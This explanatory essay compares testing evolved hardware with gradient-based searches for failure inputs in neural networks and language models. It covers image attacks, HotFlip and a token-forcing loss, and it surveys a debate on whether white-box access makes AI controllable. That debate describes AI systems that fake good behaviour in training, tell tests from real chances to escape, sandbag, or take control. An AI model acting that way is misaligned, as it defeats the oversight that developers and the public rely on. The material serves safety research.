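# Gradient-based search for failure inputs: what it adds to the testing of trained networks compared with physical evolved designs

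## How evolved circuits and trained networks are tested

Gradient-based search tests a trained neural network by looking for failure inputs, which are inputs that make the system do something its developers consider unacceptable. A neural network is in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training uses calculus to set them through many small corrections. A tester can then keep the weights fixed and use the same calculus to change the input. The tester picks a score that rises as the network's behavior gets worse, computes how each part of the input affects that score, changes the input to raise it, and repeats. Researchers began running such searches on image classifiers in the early 2010s and later extended them to language models.

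An evolved artifact is a design produced by repeated variation and selection on measured performance, without a designer deciding how the parts should work. Examples include circuits evolved on physical chips and animal brains. Trained networks are similar in that nobody specified how they do their job, so testers can't check their mechanism against a plan. Testers usually run such systems on chosen or sampled inputs and judge the outputs, without using anything inside. With a network, they can also compute gradients to search for inputs that make it fail. How useful this is in practice is an open question, especially for language models that answer in free text.

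### Thompson's tone discriminator

The best-known evolved circuit tells two tones apart. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described it in the 1997 paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The hardware was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of small logic cells. A computer writes bits into the chip's memory to set what each cell does and which neighbors it connects to. Thompson used a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip, with 18 bits per cell, so 1,800 bits specified a complete circuit.

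The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one of two square waves, 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and at 0 volts for the other. This is trivial with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither. The circuit had to distinguish periods about 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds in which each of its 100 cells reacts, and many people thought this was impossible.

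The search started from 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. For each string, a desktop computer configured the real chip, played ten half-second tones in shuffled order, five of each frequency, and measured the average output voltage during each tone. The fitness score was the gap between the averages for the two frequencies. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The program made the other 49 from parents chosen with a bias toward high scorers, often splicing two parents together and flipping an average of 2.7 bits per string. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because he had recorded only whether the output was above or below the chip's logic threshold, so small improvements did not raise the score.

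No circuit in the first population could do the task; the top scorer put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on the oscilloscope, the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped at 5,000. Each evaluation used ten half-second tones and so took five seconds. Testing 50 circuits over 5,000 generations therefore comes to 250,000 evaluations, or about 14.5 days of playing tones. Thompson gives two to three weeks for the whole experiment. Any later test of the circuit also takes roughly five seconds.

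Thompson then tested the winning circuit outside the conditions in which it evolved. At the usual chip temperature of about 31 °C, the output was a steady 5 volts at every tested frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz, which left a comfortable margin around both tones. A 60-watt light bulb next to the chip shifted those thresholds, as did opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. The output for the 10 kHz tone kept dropping briefly to 0 volts at 43 °C, and the output for the 1 kHz tone pulsed briefly upward at 23.5 °C. Loading the same bits into a different region of the chip reduced fitness by about 7 percent, but 100 more generations restored it. Performance also fell on a second, nominally identical chip.

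Newer hardware shows the same dependence, sometimes more strongly. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a current FPGA and copied it to three others of the same model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a very different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised its frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes another team's repeat of the tone experiment on modern chips, with over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier work. This speed allows more trials, but each one still consists of applying a signal and measuring the output.

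### Taking the circuit apart

To study the inside of the circuit, Thompson first identified which cells mattered. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant value and reran the fitness test. If the score did not drop, the cell stayed clamped. Repeating this left 32 of the 100 cells unclamped. A few of these had no wired path to the output, but clamping them made the output worse, so they must have affected neighboring cells by some other route, perhaps through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

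Clamping certain cells in one corner lowered fitness by less than the measurement noise, so the program clamped them all, and the combined damage was obvious. Thompson had to finish by hand, watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time in case an infrequent spike appeared.

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, tested the circuit in much more depth in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*. They fed in single pulses, which last 0.5 milliseconds for the low tone and 0.05 milliseconds for the high one, and found that the output takes its correct value within 200 nanoseconds of a pulse's end. The wiring implies that every feedback loop settles to a fixed state within about the first 20 nanoseconds of the pulse, and the power consumption did fall to its resting level. The result was puzzling because the circuit somehow retained information about the pulse's length, even though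 they could detect no activity in it for the rest of the pulse.

To observe the circuit's internal signals, the researchers routed them one at a time to an external pin, but the extra connection sometimes changed or destroyed the circuit's behavior. Such access was a standing problem in the field. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, complained that test equipment can reach only a small region of an FPGA. The researchers also simulated the circuit, trying many combinations of time delays and stray capacitances, and rebuilt it from separate chips. Neither version reproduced the successful behavior. They worked out how the later stages turn a small initial difference into a clean output, but they could only guess at the source of that difference, which may have been some unknown capacitance charging slowly during the pulse.

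Thompson and Layzell warn that short fitness tests can miss failures that appear later. Experimenters keep the tests short because they are the bottleneck in evolution, but even simple dynamical systems can run normally for a long while and then switch abruptly into another mode. A five-second trial cannot distinguish such a circuit from a sound one. Thompson and Layzell did not know how the tone discriminator's timing worked, but their analysis showed that a slow drift into misbehavior was highly unlikely, because every high half-cycle of the input forces the circuit back into the same static state.

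Thompson had all 1,800 bits of the design, but the circuit's behavior also depended on the particular piece of silicon and its temperature, and nobody had a formula for how these combined. Without a formula, a tester cannot compute gradients except by fitting a differentiable approximation, called a surrogate model, to the measurements.

### The input gradient

A neural network's weights do supply the formula for its output. A copy of the network on another computer produces the same numbers from the same input, apart from small rounding differences. White-box access means being able to read a model's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes) and to compute gradients through it.

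*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts testing techniques by the access they require. Test sets, handwritten attacks and gradient-free search need only queries. Gradient-free search uses only outputs or scores, for instance by mutating inputs and keeping the promising ones. Thompson's program searched over designs in the same way. Gradient-based attacks and direct changes to hidden activations require access to the model's internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that queries are easy to repeat, work the same way whatever the system contains, and give results faithful to how the system would behave in use. At least the last two advantages also apply to Thompson's ten test tones.

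The input gradient is the derivative of a chosen score with respect to the input. Suppose the input is a list of *n* numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and the score is s(x). The gradient is then a list of *n* slopes, gᵢ = ∂s/∂xᵢ, and for a small change δ to the input

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Nudging each input in turn and rerunning the system gives the slopes in *n* + 1 runs, while a backward pass computes them all at once. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of the technique, uses the example y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The forward pass computes ln 2 = 0.693, 2 × 5 = 10 and sin 5 = −0.959, which combine to give y = 11.652, and stores the intermediate values.

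The backward pass starts at the output and works toward the inputs, computing at each step how much y would change if that quantity changed. The slope of y is 1 with respect to the logarithm and the product, and −1 with respect to the sine. x₁ feeds the logarithm, with slope 1/2, and the product, with slope 5, so its total slope is 5.5. x₂ feeds the product, with slope 2, and the sine, with slope 0.284, which is subtracted, so its total slope is 1.716. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 raises y by about 0.055, as the slope of 5.5 predicts.

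Both slopes came out of a single sweep. The backward pass saves work by handling each step that the inputs share only once, however many inputs feed into it. The survey puts the computation needed for a full gradient at less than 6 times that needed to run the function, and typically 2 to 3 times; *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at about 4 to 5. The multiple does not grow with the number of inputs, which matters more than its exact value. Numerical analysts call this the cheap gradient principle, and *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits the observation to Phil Wolfe. The drawback is memory, since the machine must either store the intermediate values from the forward pass or compute them again.

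The advantage of a backward pass therefore grows with the number of inputs. It saves nothing for a device with one adjustable input, where two measurements give the slope, but for an image with 784 pixels it replaces 785 runs with computation equivalent to a few runs.

### Attacks on image classifiers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change *r* to an image *x* that makes a classifier assign a wrong label of the tester's choice, with every pixel still in range. Among the first targets were images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels (28 by 28) and brightness from 0 to 1. Because this problem is too hard to solve exactly, they used a gradient-based optimizer to minimize a weighted sum of the size of *r* and the network's loss on the wrong label (loss is the error measure that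 training reduces). They adjusted the weighting until the wrong label appeared.

Szegedy and colleagues' gradient-based search found failures for every image they tried, in every network they studied. On the digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51 percent of them right. Szegedy and colleagues describe the failures as low-probability pockets around ordinary images, which random sampling seldom hits. Random noise is a weak baseline, however. The comparison omits gradient-free searches that use the result of each trial to choose the next, which would have done better than random noise.

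Their optimizer was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the loss on the correct label, ∇ₓL is its input gradient, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. All the pixels change at once by the full ε, each getting brighter or darker depending on the sign of its gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works.

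Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a crude step should succeed. In a sum of *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, if every input moves by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the sum increases by εmn. This increase grows with *n* even though no input moves by more than ε. If each input instead moves by ε in a random direction, the movements mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only εm√n when the weights are equal in size. For 784 pixels, the aligned change is then 28 times as large as the random one.

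Thompson's corner cells are a similar case. Each cell's influence was too small to measure through the chip's noise, but the influences added up. In a trained network, a backward pass calculates the slope for each input to numerical precision, however small that slope is, and a search can then use all the slopes at once.

The experiments support the argument. The error rate of a simple linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent when the digits were altered with ε = 0.25, which left them readable to people. A more complex network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. On photographs, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change a large classifier's label. Training the same kind of network on altered images reduced its error rate on such images to 17.9 percent.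 Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates between 86 and 90 percent.

A one-step attack uses only the slopes at the starting point, but the slopes change as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step takes a pixel outside the permitted range, the method moves it back to the nearest edge, which is the "projection" in the name. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.10 and a step size of 0.04. If its slope keeps the same sign, the pixel moves to 0.54, then 0.58, then 0.62, which the projection reduces to 0.60. If the slope changes sign after the second step because the other pixels have moved too, the third step returns the pixel to 0.54, whereas the one-step attack would still have moved it to 0.60.

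Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined testing and training in one problem, which is to choose the weights that minimize the average loss after an adversary has made the permitted change to each image that maximizes it. The adversary's part is worst-case search, or optimization aimed at the input with the worst outcome. Because the loss surface has many separate peaks and a gradient climbs only the nearest, this search could miss the highest. To check, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers.

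Mądry and colleagues conjecture from this that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD, so a network robust to PGD should be robust to all such attacks. They concede that the loss could have an isolated, much higher peak that gradients don't lead to. Their evidence is good, but it covers only five images per dataset and small pixel changes.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports how networks trained to resist attack performed with and without white-box access. The CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of about 64 percent against attackers who could not use its gradients, but only 46 percent against projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses them. The accuracies for the handwritten-digit network were 95 and 89 percent. Testing without gradients would therefore have overestimated accuracy under attack by about 18 percentage points for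 the CIFAR-10 network and 6 for the digit network.

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini finds it odd that gradient descent can find an image classifier's failures almost automatically, while people have to find the bugs in a compiled C++ program one by one. Even so, researchers repeatedly ran the search incorrectly. One defense, published at a leading security conference, came with an attack that raised accuracy from 92 percent to 100 percent on the subset of images that Carlini ran. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character of code, and accuracy dropped to 5 percent. When a gradient search finds nothing, the score alone doesn't show whether the network is robust or the search was faulty. Failures have also proved much easier to find than to remove. Carlini says the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under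 a standard suite of attacks has hardly moved since about 2020, after some 9,000 papers on the subject.

### Counting the tests

To learn how each configuration bit affects Thompson's circuit, a tester has to flip the bits one at a time and run the fitness test after each flip. With 1,800 bits and 5 seconds per test, this takes 2.5 hours. Testing every pair of flips would take about 94 days.

But this sweep tests the design, since every flip makes a slightly different circuit. Its counterpart in a network is the gradient with respect to the weights, which training uses. A search for failure inputs has to vary the circuit's input, and square waves vary only in frequency. Testing a hundred frequencies for five seconds each takes a little over eight minutes. Repeating this at ten temperatures would take about 83 minutes, plus the time to warm and cool the chip. A tester can more or less cover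 so few dimensions, so a gradient would add little. The frequency and temperature sweep leaves out other waveforms, and an 83-minute test would not catch the rare, late misbehavior that Thompson and Layzell worried about.

A language model reads a prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 20 × 32,000, or about 640,000, possible single-token swaps. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and one backward pass gives the slope of the score with respect to every number at every position. Multiplying these slopes by the difference between a candidate token's vector and the current one gives an estimate of how the swap would change the score. One backward pass and a little multiplication therefore give estimates for all the swaps, whereas running the model on each would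 take about 640,000 forward passes. Computing the gradient takes at most as much computation as six forward passes, a saving of more than 100,000-fold. However, the estimates assume that the score changes in a straight line, and a swap can change the vector by a large amount, so methods that search over tokens use the estimates to draw up a shortlist and then run the model on those candidates.

However, with 32,000 choices at each of 20 positions, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible prompts, and the 640,000 neighbors of any one prompt are roughly one part in 10⁸⁴ of them. Testing them all at a billion prompts a second would take around 10⁸¹ seconds, so a full sweep of the language model is impossible, although computing its gradient takes very little compute. The circuit has no usable gradient, but testers hardly need one to cover its frequency range.

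However, a large space is not necessarily hard to search. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 8-bit images of 784 pixels, far more than there are 20-token prompts, yet gradient attacks on such images succeed almost every time. Prompts are harder to search this way because a pixel's value can be changed slightly in the direction of the gradient, but a token has to be replaced with a different token, and there may be none nearby in that direction.

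## Three views of what gradient search is worth

People disagree about how much gradients help a tester, even when they agree on how gradients work. Some think gradients give developers a large advantage, since nobody can search a brain or an evolved circuit this way. Others accept that developers have this access but deny that it can show a system to be safe. A third, more practical group thinks that searching for the worst case matters a great deal, but that people, language models and random mutation can do it about as well as gradients. Optimists and pessimists about AI risk argued over much of this in late 2023, after the researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published the essay *AI is easy to control*.

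### The case for a large advantage

Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, is much more pessimistic, but quotes their central comparison between raising a child and training a neural network. Parents and teachers have to shape a child from the outside, through examples, rewards and punishments, and children often do the opposite of what the adults intended. If adults could observe and modify the child's whole brain, an optimization algorithm could calculate how much to change each synapse to produce the behavior they wanted. Developers can already do this with a neural network, a method Pope and Belrose call white-box optimization.

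Pope similarly considers evolution's cycle of copying, scoring and selecting much weaker per step than gradient descent. Thompson's program had to use this cycle because it had no gradients to guide which bits it flipped.

White-box optimization in this sense mostly means changing a network's weights, whereas a search for failure inputs leaves them unchanged. In 2023, Pope extended the argument to inputs. A developer controls all of a model's input and can try one prompt after another with nothing carried over from earlier attempts. Often the developer can also optimize a prompt against the model's internals to make it as convincing to the model as possible, which nobody can do to a person. Pope and Belrose add that a developer can reset the model's memory after each trial, which makes experiments perfectly repeatable, unlike psychology experiments.

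Carl Shulman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a more specific account of what a search might find. In the first part of his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he explained why an AI that wanted to take control might behave well throughout training. If it behaved badly, training would change it and make its goal less likely to be achieved. It would act differently only once it could seize the process that rewards it. Shulman compared this to King Lear, whose daughters flattered him until he had given his kingdom away. Ordinary tests would do little to distinguish such a model from a loyal one, because both would pass.

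In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Patel asks why Shulman puts the chance of a forcible takeover at only one in four or one in five. Part of the answer is that developers can build situations in which good and bad motives lead to different behavior. An AI that always knew when it could get away with something would pass all of these tests, but a more limited AI would have to judge each case and would sometimes be wrong.

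Shulman also thinks that the AI's own knowledge could help its testers. A model with an elaborate plan must know, at least some of the time, what opportunity it is waiting for and how it would tell a real one from a test. Developers can ask it to describe a situation in which a copy of it would break the rules, and reward descriptions that turn out to be right. If the model answers that the copy would first check whether its surroundings were consistent, the developers could look for the internal state that means "the checks have passed", produce it directly (a method called relaxed adversarial training) and see whether the model misbehaves. Since people see the results of each experiment, they can keep training the model to propose better ones.

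Patel objects that a person who gets a shock for every lie the detector catches might simply become a better liar. Shulman answers that polygraphs measure bodily signs that people can learn to control, and that researchers can test whether AI detectors share this weakness by trying to train a model to say that the sky is green without setting off the detector. Patel then points out that spies in the Manhattan Project did good scientific work while passing on secrets. Shulman replies that nobody was rewiring the spies' brains slightly after each action according to how much it had helped the project.

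This scheme uses gradients to train the model to give revealing answers, and it needs access to the model's internals to produce the false state. But the model itself suggests the candidate situations, and the argument doesn't require an input gradient. The scheme also depends on the model not underperforming on purpose. Shulman thinks a model might manage to do this even when good performance earns it a reward, but considers it relatively unlikely.

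Casper and colleagues argue for white-box access in audits on more practical grounds. An auditor who can only send queries can try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so the results depend heavily on the auditor's choices. Gradients remove some of this guesswork. With query-only access, a developer who knows the tests can also change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying flaw.

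Casper and colleagues also point out that many attacks without access to a model's internals use gradients indirectly. The attacker may compute gradients on a different model and hope that the resulting input also works on the target, or may estimate the target's slopes from many queries, when an auditor with access could get them from one backward pass. They conclude that white-box audits are better at finding problems, even in a system that the public will only be able to query.

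Giving outsiders this access creates a risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their computations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An interface flexible enough for any test might still let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and they say designing a good one remains an open research problem. They also suggest that auditors could work at the developer's offices under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors, already inspects nuclear facilities on site. Companies have also argued that outsiders don't need such access. When Google lobbied the European Union on its AI law in 2021, it said that methods such as input/output auditing would always be better than direct access to source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

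### Access without assurance

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI risk, skimmed Pope and Belrose's essay and wrote a short reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). Soares objects that having a network's weights is far from understanding what happens inside it. Research on the inner workings of networks is slow, and Soares expects it to help people make AI more capable before it helps them make AI safe.

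Pope replied in the comments on *Quick takes* that Soares had misread the claim, which had almost nothing to do with understanding. Pope wrote that white-box optimization is better than black-box optimization at controlling a system, even if the person using it has no idea how the system works. Pope is right on this point. Szegedy and colleagues found failures in image classifiers that nobody could explain, and a backward pass doesn't require anyone to interpret the numbers.

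Byrnes proposes that everyone stop using the phrase "white box", which caused much of the confusion, and agree on two facts instead. First, if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it did not answer "banana", while the designers of an airplane or the programmers of the Linux kernel can usually explain a quirk much sooner. Second, anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, which is impossible even with a mouse's brain. Byrnes thinks that neither fact should be enough to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Byrnes's post, suspects that a rigorous way of answering the "apple" question is less than a decade away. Nobody could fully explain Thompson's circuit or run gradient descent on it.

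Pope's reply does not answer another of Soares's objections. Soares expects that a capable AI will find ways to distinguish a real chance to escape human control from a staged one. Developers can design simulations that should fool the AI if their theory of how it thinks is right, but they can properly test that theory only when the AI has a real chance to escape, and a mistake then could be fatal. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, another reply to the essay, also argues that being able to run experiments does not guarantee that they will reveal every problem beforehand.

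Pope and Belrose argue that gradient descent would tend to dismantle a secret plan to kill people, because the network could use that circuitry to improve its performance instead. *Some quick thoughts* objects that an AI with an unrelated goal would get a high score if it understood that it needed one, and that training would then improve its ability to score well without changing the goal.

Training could remove the plan if the plan raised the network's loss, either by taking up useful capacity or by causing occasional mistakes. But if a loyal network and a disloyal one give the same answers to every training input, they have the same loss, so the loss doesn't favor either. Somebody then has to find an input on which the disloyal network behaves differently and add it to the training data. Pope and Belrose's argument about weights may therefore need a successful search over inputs.

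Byrnes doubts that experiments on future systems will be as repeatable as Pope and Belrose say. Some kinds of AI keep learning while they run, so a system that had read the morning newspaper would not be quite the same one that developers tested the day before. Belrose replies that developers can include this learning in their experiments by letting the system learn for a while in different environments and watching what happens. They can also return it to an earlier state. Belrose maintains that the argument applies to a very wide range of designs, provided that developers use white-box optimization to align them. Belrose also thinks that developers who had only prompts would still be better placed than people who try to influence other people, because developers can run many controlled experiments.

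Sam Marks, in another comment on Byrnes's post, agrees that white-box access is an advantage and is very optimistic about systems not much smarter than people. He worries about far more capable systems that behave well in the laboratory and are then deployed in the world, where many of their interactions would be hard for developers to monitor.

Marks also disagrees with Pope and Belrose about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. Pope and Belrose don't count them as evidence that AI is hard to control, because the person who writes the prompt is controlling the model. Marks replies that the developer wanted a model that would never say anything racist, whatever it read, and has failed if a little pressure makes it do so. Marks's reading is more useful for testing, because the output is just as unacceptable to the developer no matter who wrote the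 prompt.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), had described the underlying difficulty in 2018. Good average performance is not enough if a single failure can cause irreversible damage. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs would miss the problem 99.9 percent of the time, but a service that answered a billion requests a day would run into it about once a day. Christiano was less concerned with ordinary mistakes than with malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to actively cause harm. He considered adversarial training, verification and transparency promising techniques.

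In adversarial training, developers train an adversary to look for inputs that cause a catastrophe, then train the model on the inputs it finds. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes up this proposal for cases where rewarding acceptable behavior may not be enough. Christiano worries that some failures will always remain. If the adversary needed 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure, the 30th would take about 34 years, and a million times as much computing power would find only about 20 more in that time. The world is much more complex than any training procedure, so real use would expose failures that the adversary never reached.

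Christiano hoped to improve the odds by making the adversary's job easier. One reader of the 2018 essay accepted that an adversary with enough extra information might find every failure, but saw no way for the developers to know whether it had. As with attacks on image classifiers, a search that finds no failures might just be too weak to find them.

Verification would avoid this problem by proving mathematically that no input makes the system behave badly. Checking every possible input would prove this, but there are far too many to check, so researchers need a shorter argument. They also need an exact definition of "badly", and Christiano thought that finding one looked at first like the more serious obstacle. A slow but trustworthy model might serve as the definition. Its speed would matter less because it would not have to run once the system was in use.

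Transparency means looking inside the model for the reasons behind its behavior. Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. After a few generations of selection, every human solves whatever problem the aliens set, and behavioral tests show nothing wrong. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might learn that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop once they saw a chance to escape.

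Christiano thought networks trained by gradient descent might be easier to inspect than this story suggests. A part of the network that does nothing during training can't become intelligent, so any part capable of a clever betrayal must already be active on the training data. Researchers can look for it there. But if developers keep training away the failures they can see, the only ones left may be hidden. Christiano expected all three approaches to be very difficult, though no convincing obstacle had ruled any of them out.

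Casper and colleagues give a smaller example of how access could provide evidence that a failure is absent. An auditor wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. Comparing answers can expose this behavior but can't rule it out, because the next answer might be biased even if all the previous ones looked fair. But if a classifier with access to the model's internal representations could not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the model would have little basis for tailoring its answers. A gradient search can't provide such evidence by itself, because it can only show that a failure exists.

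### Searching without gradients

The best support for searching without gradients comes from Casper and colleagues, in the same paper that argues for white-box audits. They concede that several gradient-free methods are competitive, particularly against language models. Some make small changes to a prompt and keep the ones that help. Others sample huge numbers of candidates, breed prompts with an evolutionary algorithm, or train a second model by reinforcement learning to write them. Some of the most effective attacks are prompts written by people, alone or with the help of a program. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* also notes that researchers have carried out many attacks without access to a model's internals, and concludes that keeping those internals secret is not a reliable defense.

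The reason may be that a gradient helps a search only to propose candidates, not to score them. For images, proposing candidates is most of the task, but for text the gradient gives only rough estimates of how swapping a single token would change the score. A person can rewrite a polite request as an urgent order from a manager, which changes dozens of tokens at once, even if none of the changes would have raised the score by itself. A language model can propose thousands of such rewrites. Random mutation changes text without regard to meaning, but each attempt takes little compute.

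Thompson's experiment gives this view some support from outside machine learning, because a more informative fitness score, not a gradient, rescued his search. A tester with a limited budget might likewise gain more from a better way of judging answers than from access to the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and says that such access avoids some of the risks of stronger access. The paper leaves open when auditors should have more. If searches without gradients work nearly as well as gradient-based ones, anyone who wants access to the weights should have to explain what they would find with it.

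Casper and colleagues argue that searches with and without gradients would find different failures. Searches without gradients often produce prompts in natural language, while gradient-based searches are the best at producing strings that look like gibberish to people, which a person or a query-only search would be unlikely to find. An auditor can also combine the methods, for example by starting a gradient search from a prompt that a person wrote. How much these strings matter depends on who will use the system. Ordinary users are unlikely to type one, but an attacker might paste one in.

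### The questions that divide them

Experiments can measure how much gradients add to a search over text. If Pope is right about prompts, a search with gradients should find failures that people, sampling and mutation miss given similar time and computing power. Finding different failures would also be useful, but only if those failures matter in use.

Pope's position depends on search finding failures that ordinary tests miss, and so does the position of people who prefer to search without gradients. A developer who already catches nearly every serious failure with a good set of sample prompts has little reason to run either kind of search. Christiano's argument suggests that rare failures are the ones to worry about, but it doesn't show how many of them a particular model has.

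A search also needs a definition of failure that a computer can turn into a score. The correct label provides one for handwritten digits, but somebody has to judge essays, advice or long plans, and Marks worries about the difference between what looks good to human evaluators and what they actually want. Shulman suggested to Patel setting tasks with an unmistakable result, such as training an AI on an isolated computer to break through the restrictions and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, the break-in worked, even if nobody understands how. Most of the failures that developers worry about have no such unmistakable result.

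Shulman's idea of creating a false belief inside a model raises a different difficulty. A model might misbehave in an internal state that no real input would produce, leading researchers to reject a model that is harmless in practice. Or they might fail to reproduce the state that a real opportunity to misbehave would create, and pass a dangerous model. To trust such tests, developers need to know how closely the states they create match those that real inputs produce.

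Some triggers may be impossible for any search to find. For instance, a model could behave well until its input contained the factors of a number too large for its testers to factor. Shulman hopes that the model holds information about its own trigger and that training can get it to report it. If training can't do this, better search would make testing more thorough but would still miss the cases that worry Soares most.

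## How gradients guide a search over prompts, and how much they add

The input gradient describes what would happen if a token's vector moved slightly. It doesn't directly give a better prompt, because a tester can only replace whole tokens, and a slightly moved vector almost never matches any token's. Methods for searching over prompts differ mainly in how they turn this information into real text.

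### A target string as the score

Image attacks can use the loss on the correct label as their score. A language model answers in free text, so testers usually choose a short target string and measure how likely the model is to begin its answer with it. The token-forcing loss is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to this string after the prompt. For a prompt x and a target of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ, it is

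L(x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)].

Each term measures the probability the model assigns to the next target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. The tester supplies the whole target, so a single forward pass gives all the terms without the model generating any text.

Suppose the prompt is "What color is the sky?" and the target is "The sky is green". The model might give the first three tokens of the target probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, and "green" a probability of 0.0001. The loss is then about 9.5, of which "green" contributes 9.2. If the tester adds text to the question that raises the probability of "green" to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.96. A tester looking for real failures would choose a target that could begin an unacceptable answer, although a model can begin that way and still continue harmlessly.

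### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used gradients to choose changes to text that a classifier reads character by character. It represented each character as a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 for the symbol present and 0 for the rest. A backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to every entry, including the zeros. Replacing symbol a with symbol b changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is the slope for b minus the slope for a. One forward and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for every possible swap at every position.

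HotFlip attacked a classifier that sorted news stories into four categories. The classifier labeled a sentence about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a South African township, as world news with 57 percent confidence. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", it labeled the sentence as science and technology news with 95 percent confidence. To find several changes that work together, HotFlip keeps the ten most promising partly altered texts and computes a new gradient for each after every change. When allowed to change up to 10 percent of the characters, it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90 percent confidence on more than 90 percent of the stories. An attack that tried random character changes and kept the useful ones did much worse.

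As with images, training on what the search found helped more than training on random changes. HotFlip succeeded 98 percent of the time against the ordinary classifier, 96 percent against one trained on random character changes, 87 percent against one trained on small shifts of the character vectors (which no real text produces), and 69 percent against one trained on HotFlip's own changes. Part of that last classifier's advantage comes from having been trained on a weaker version of the attack used in the test.

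Replacing whole words was harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to preserve the sentence's meaning, since changing "good" to "bad" in a film review should change the classifier's answer. Under that rule they found only 41 examples, about 2 percent of the reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly. Testers who search for prompts usually drop this rule and accept any string that causes the failure.

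For a language model, the same estimate takes the form

L(after) − L(before) ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g,

where e_old and e_new are the vectors of the two tokens and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at that position. A toy case shows how badly it can go wrong. Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens whose "vectors" are the single numbers 0, 1 and 3, and let the loss be (e − 1)². The best token is 1, with a loss of 0. The current token is 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2.

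| Swap | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 0 to 3 | −6 | +3 |
| 3 to 1 | −8 | −4 |
| 3 to 0 | −12 | −3 |

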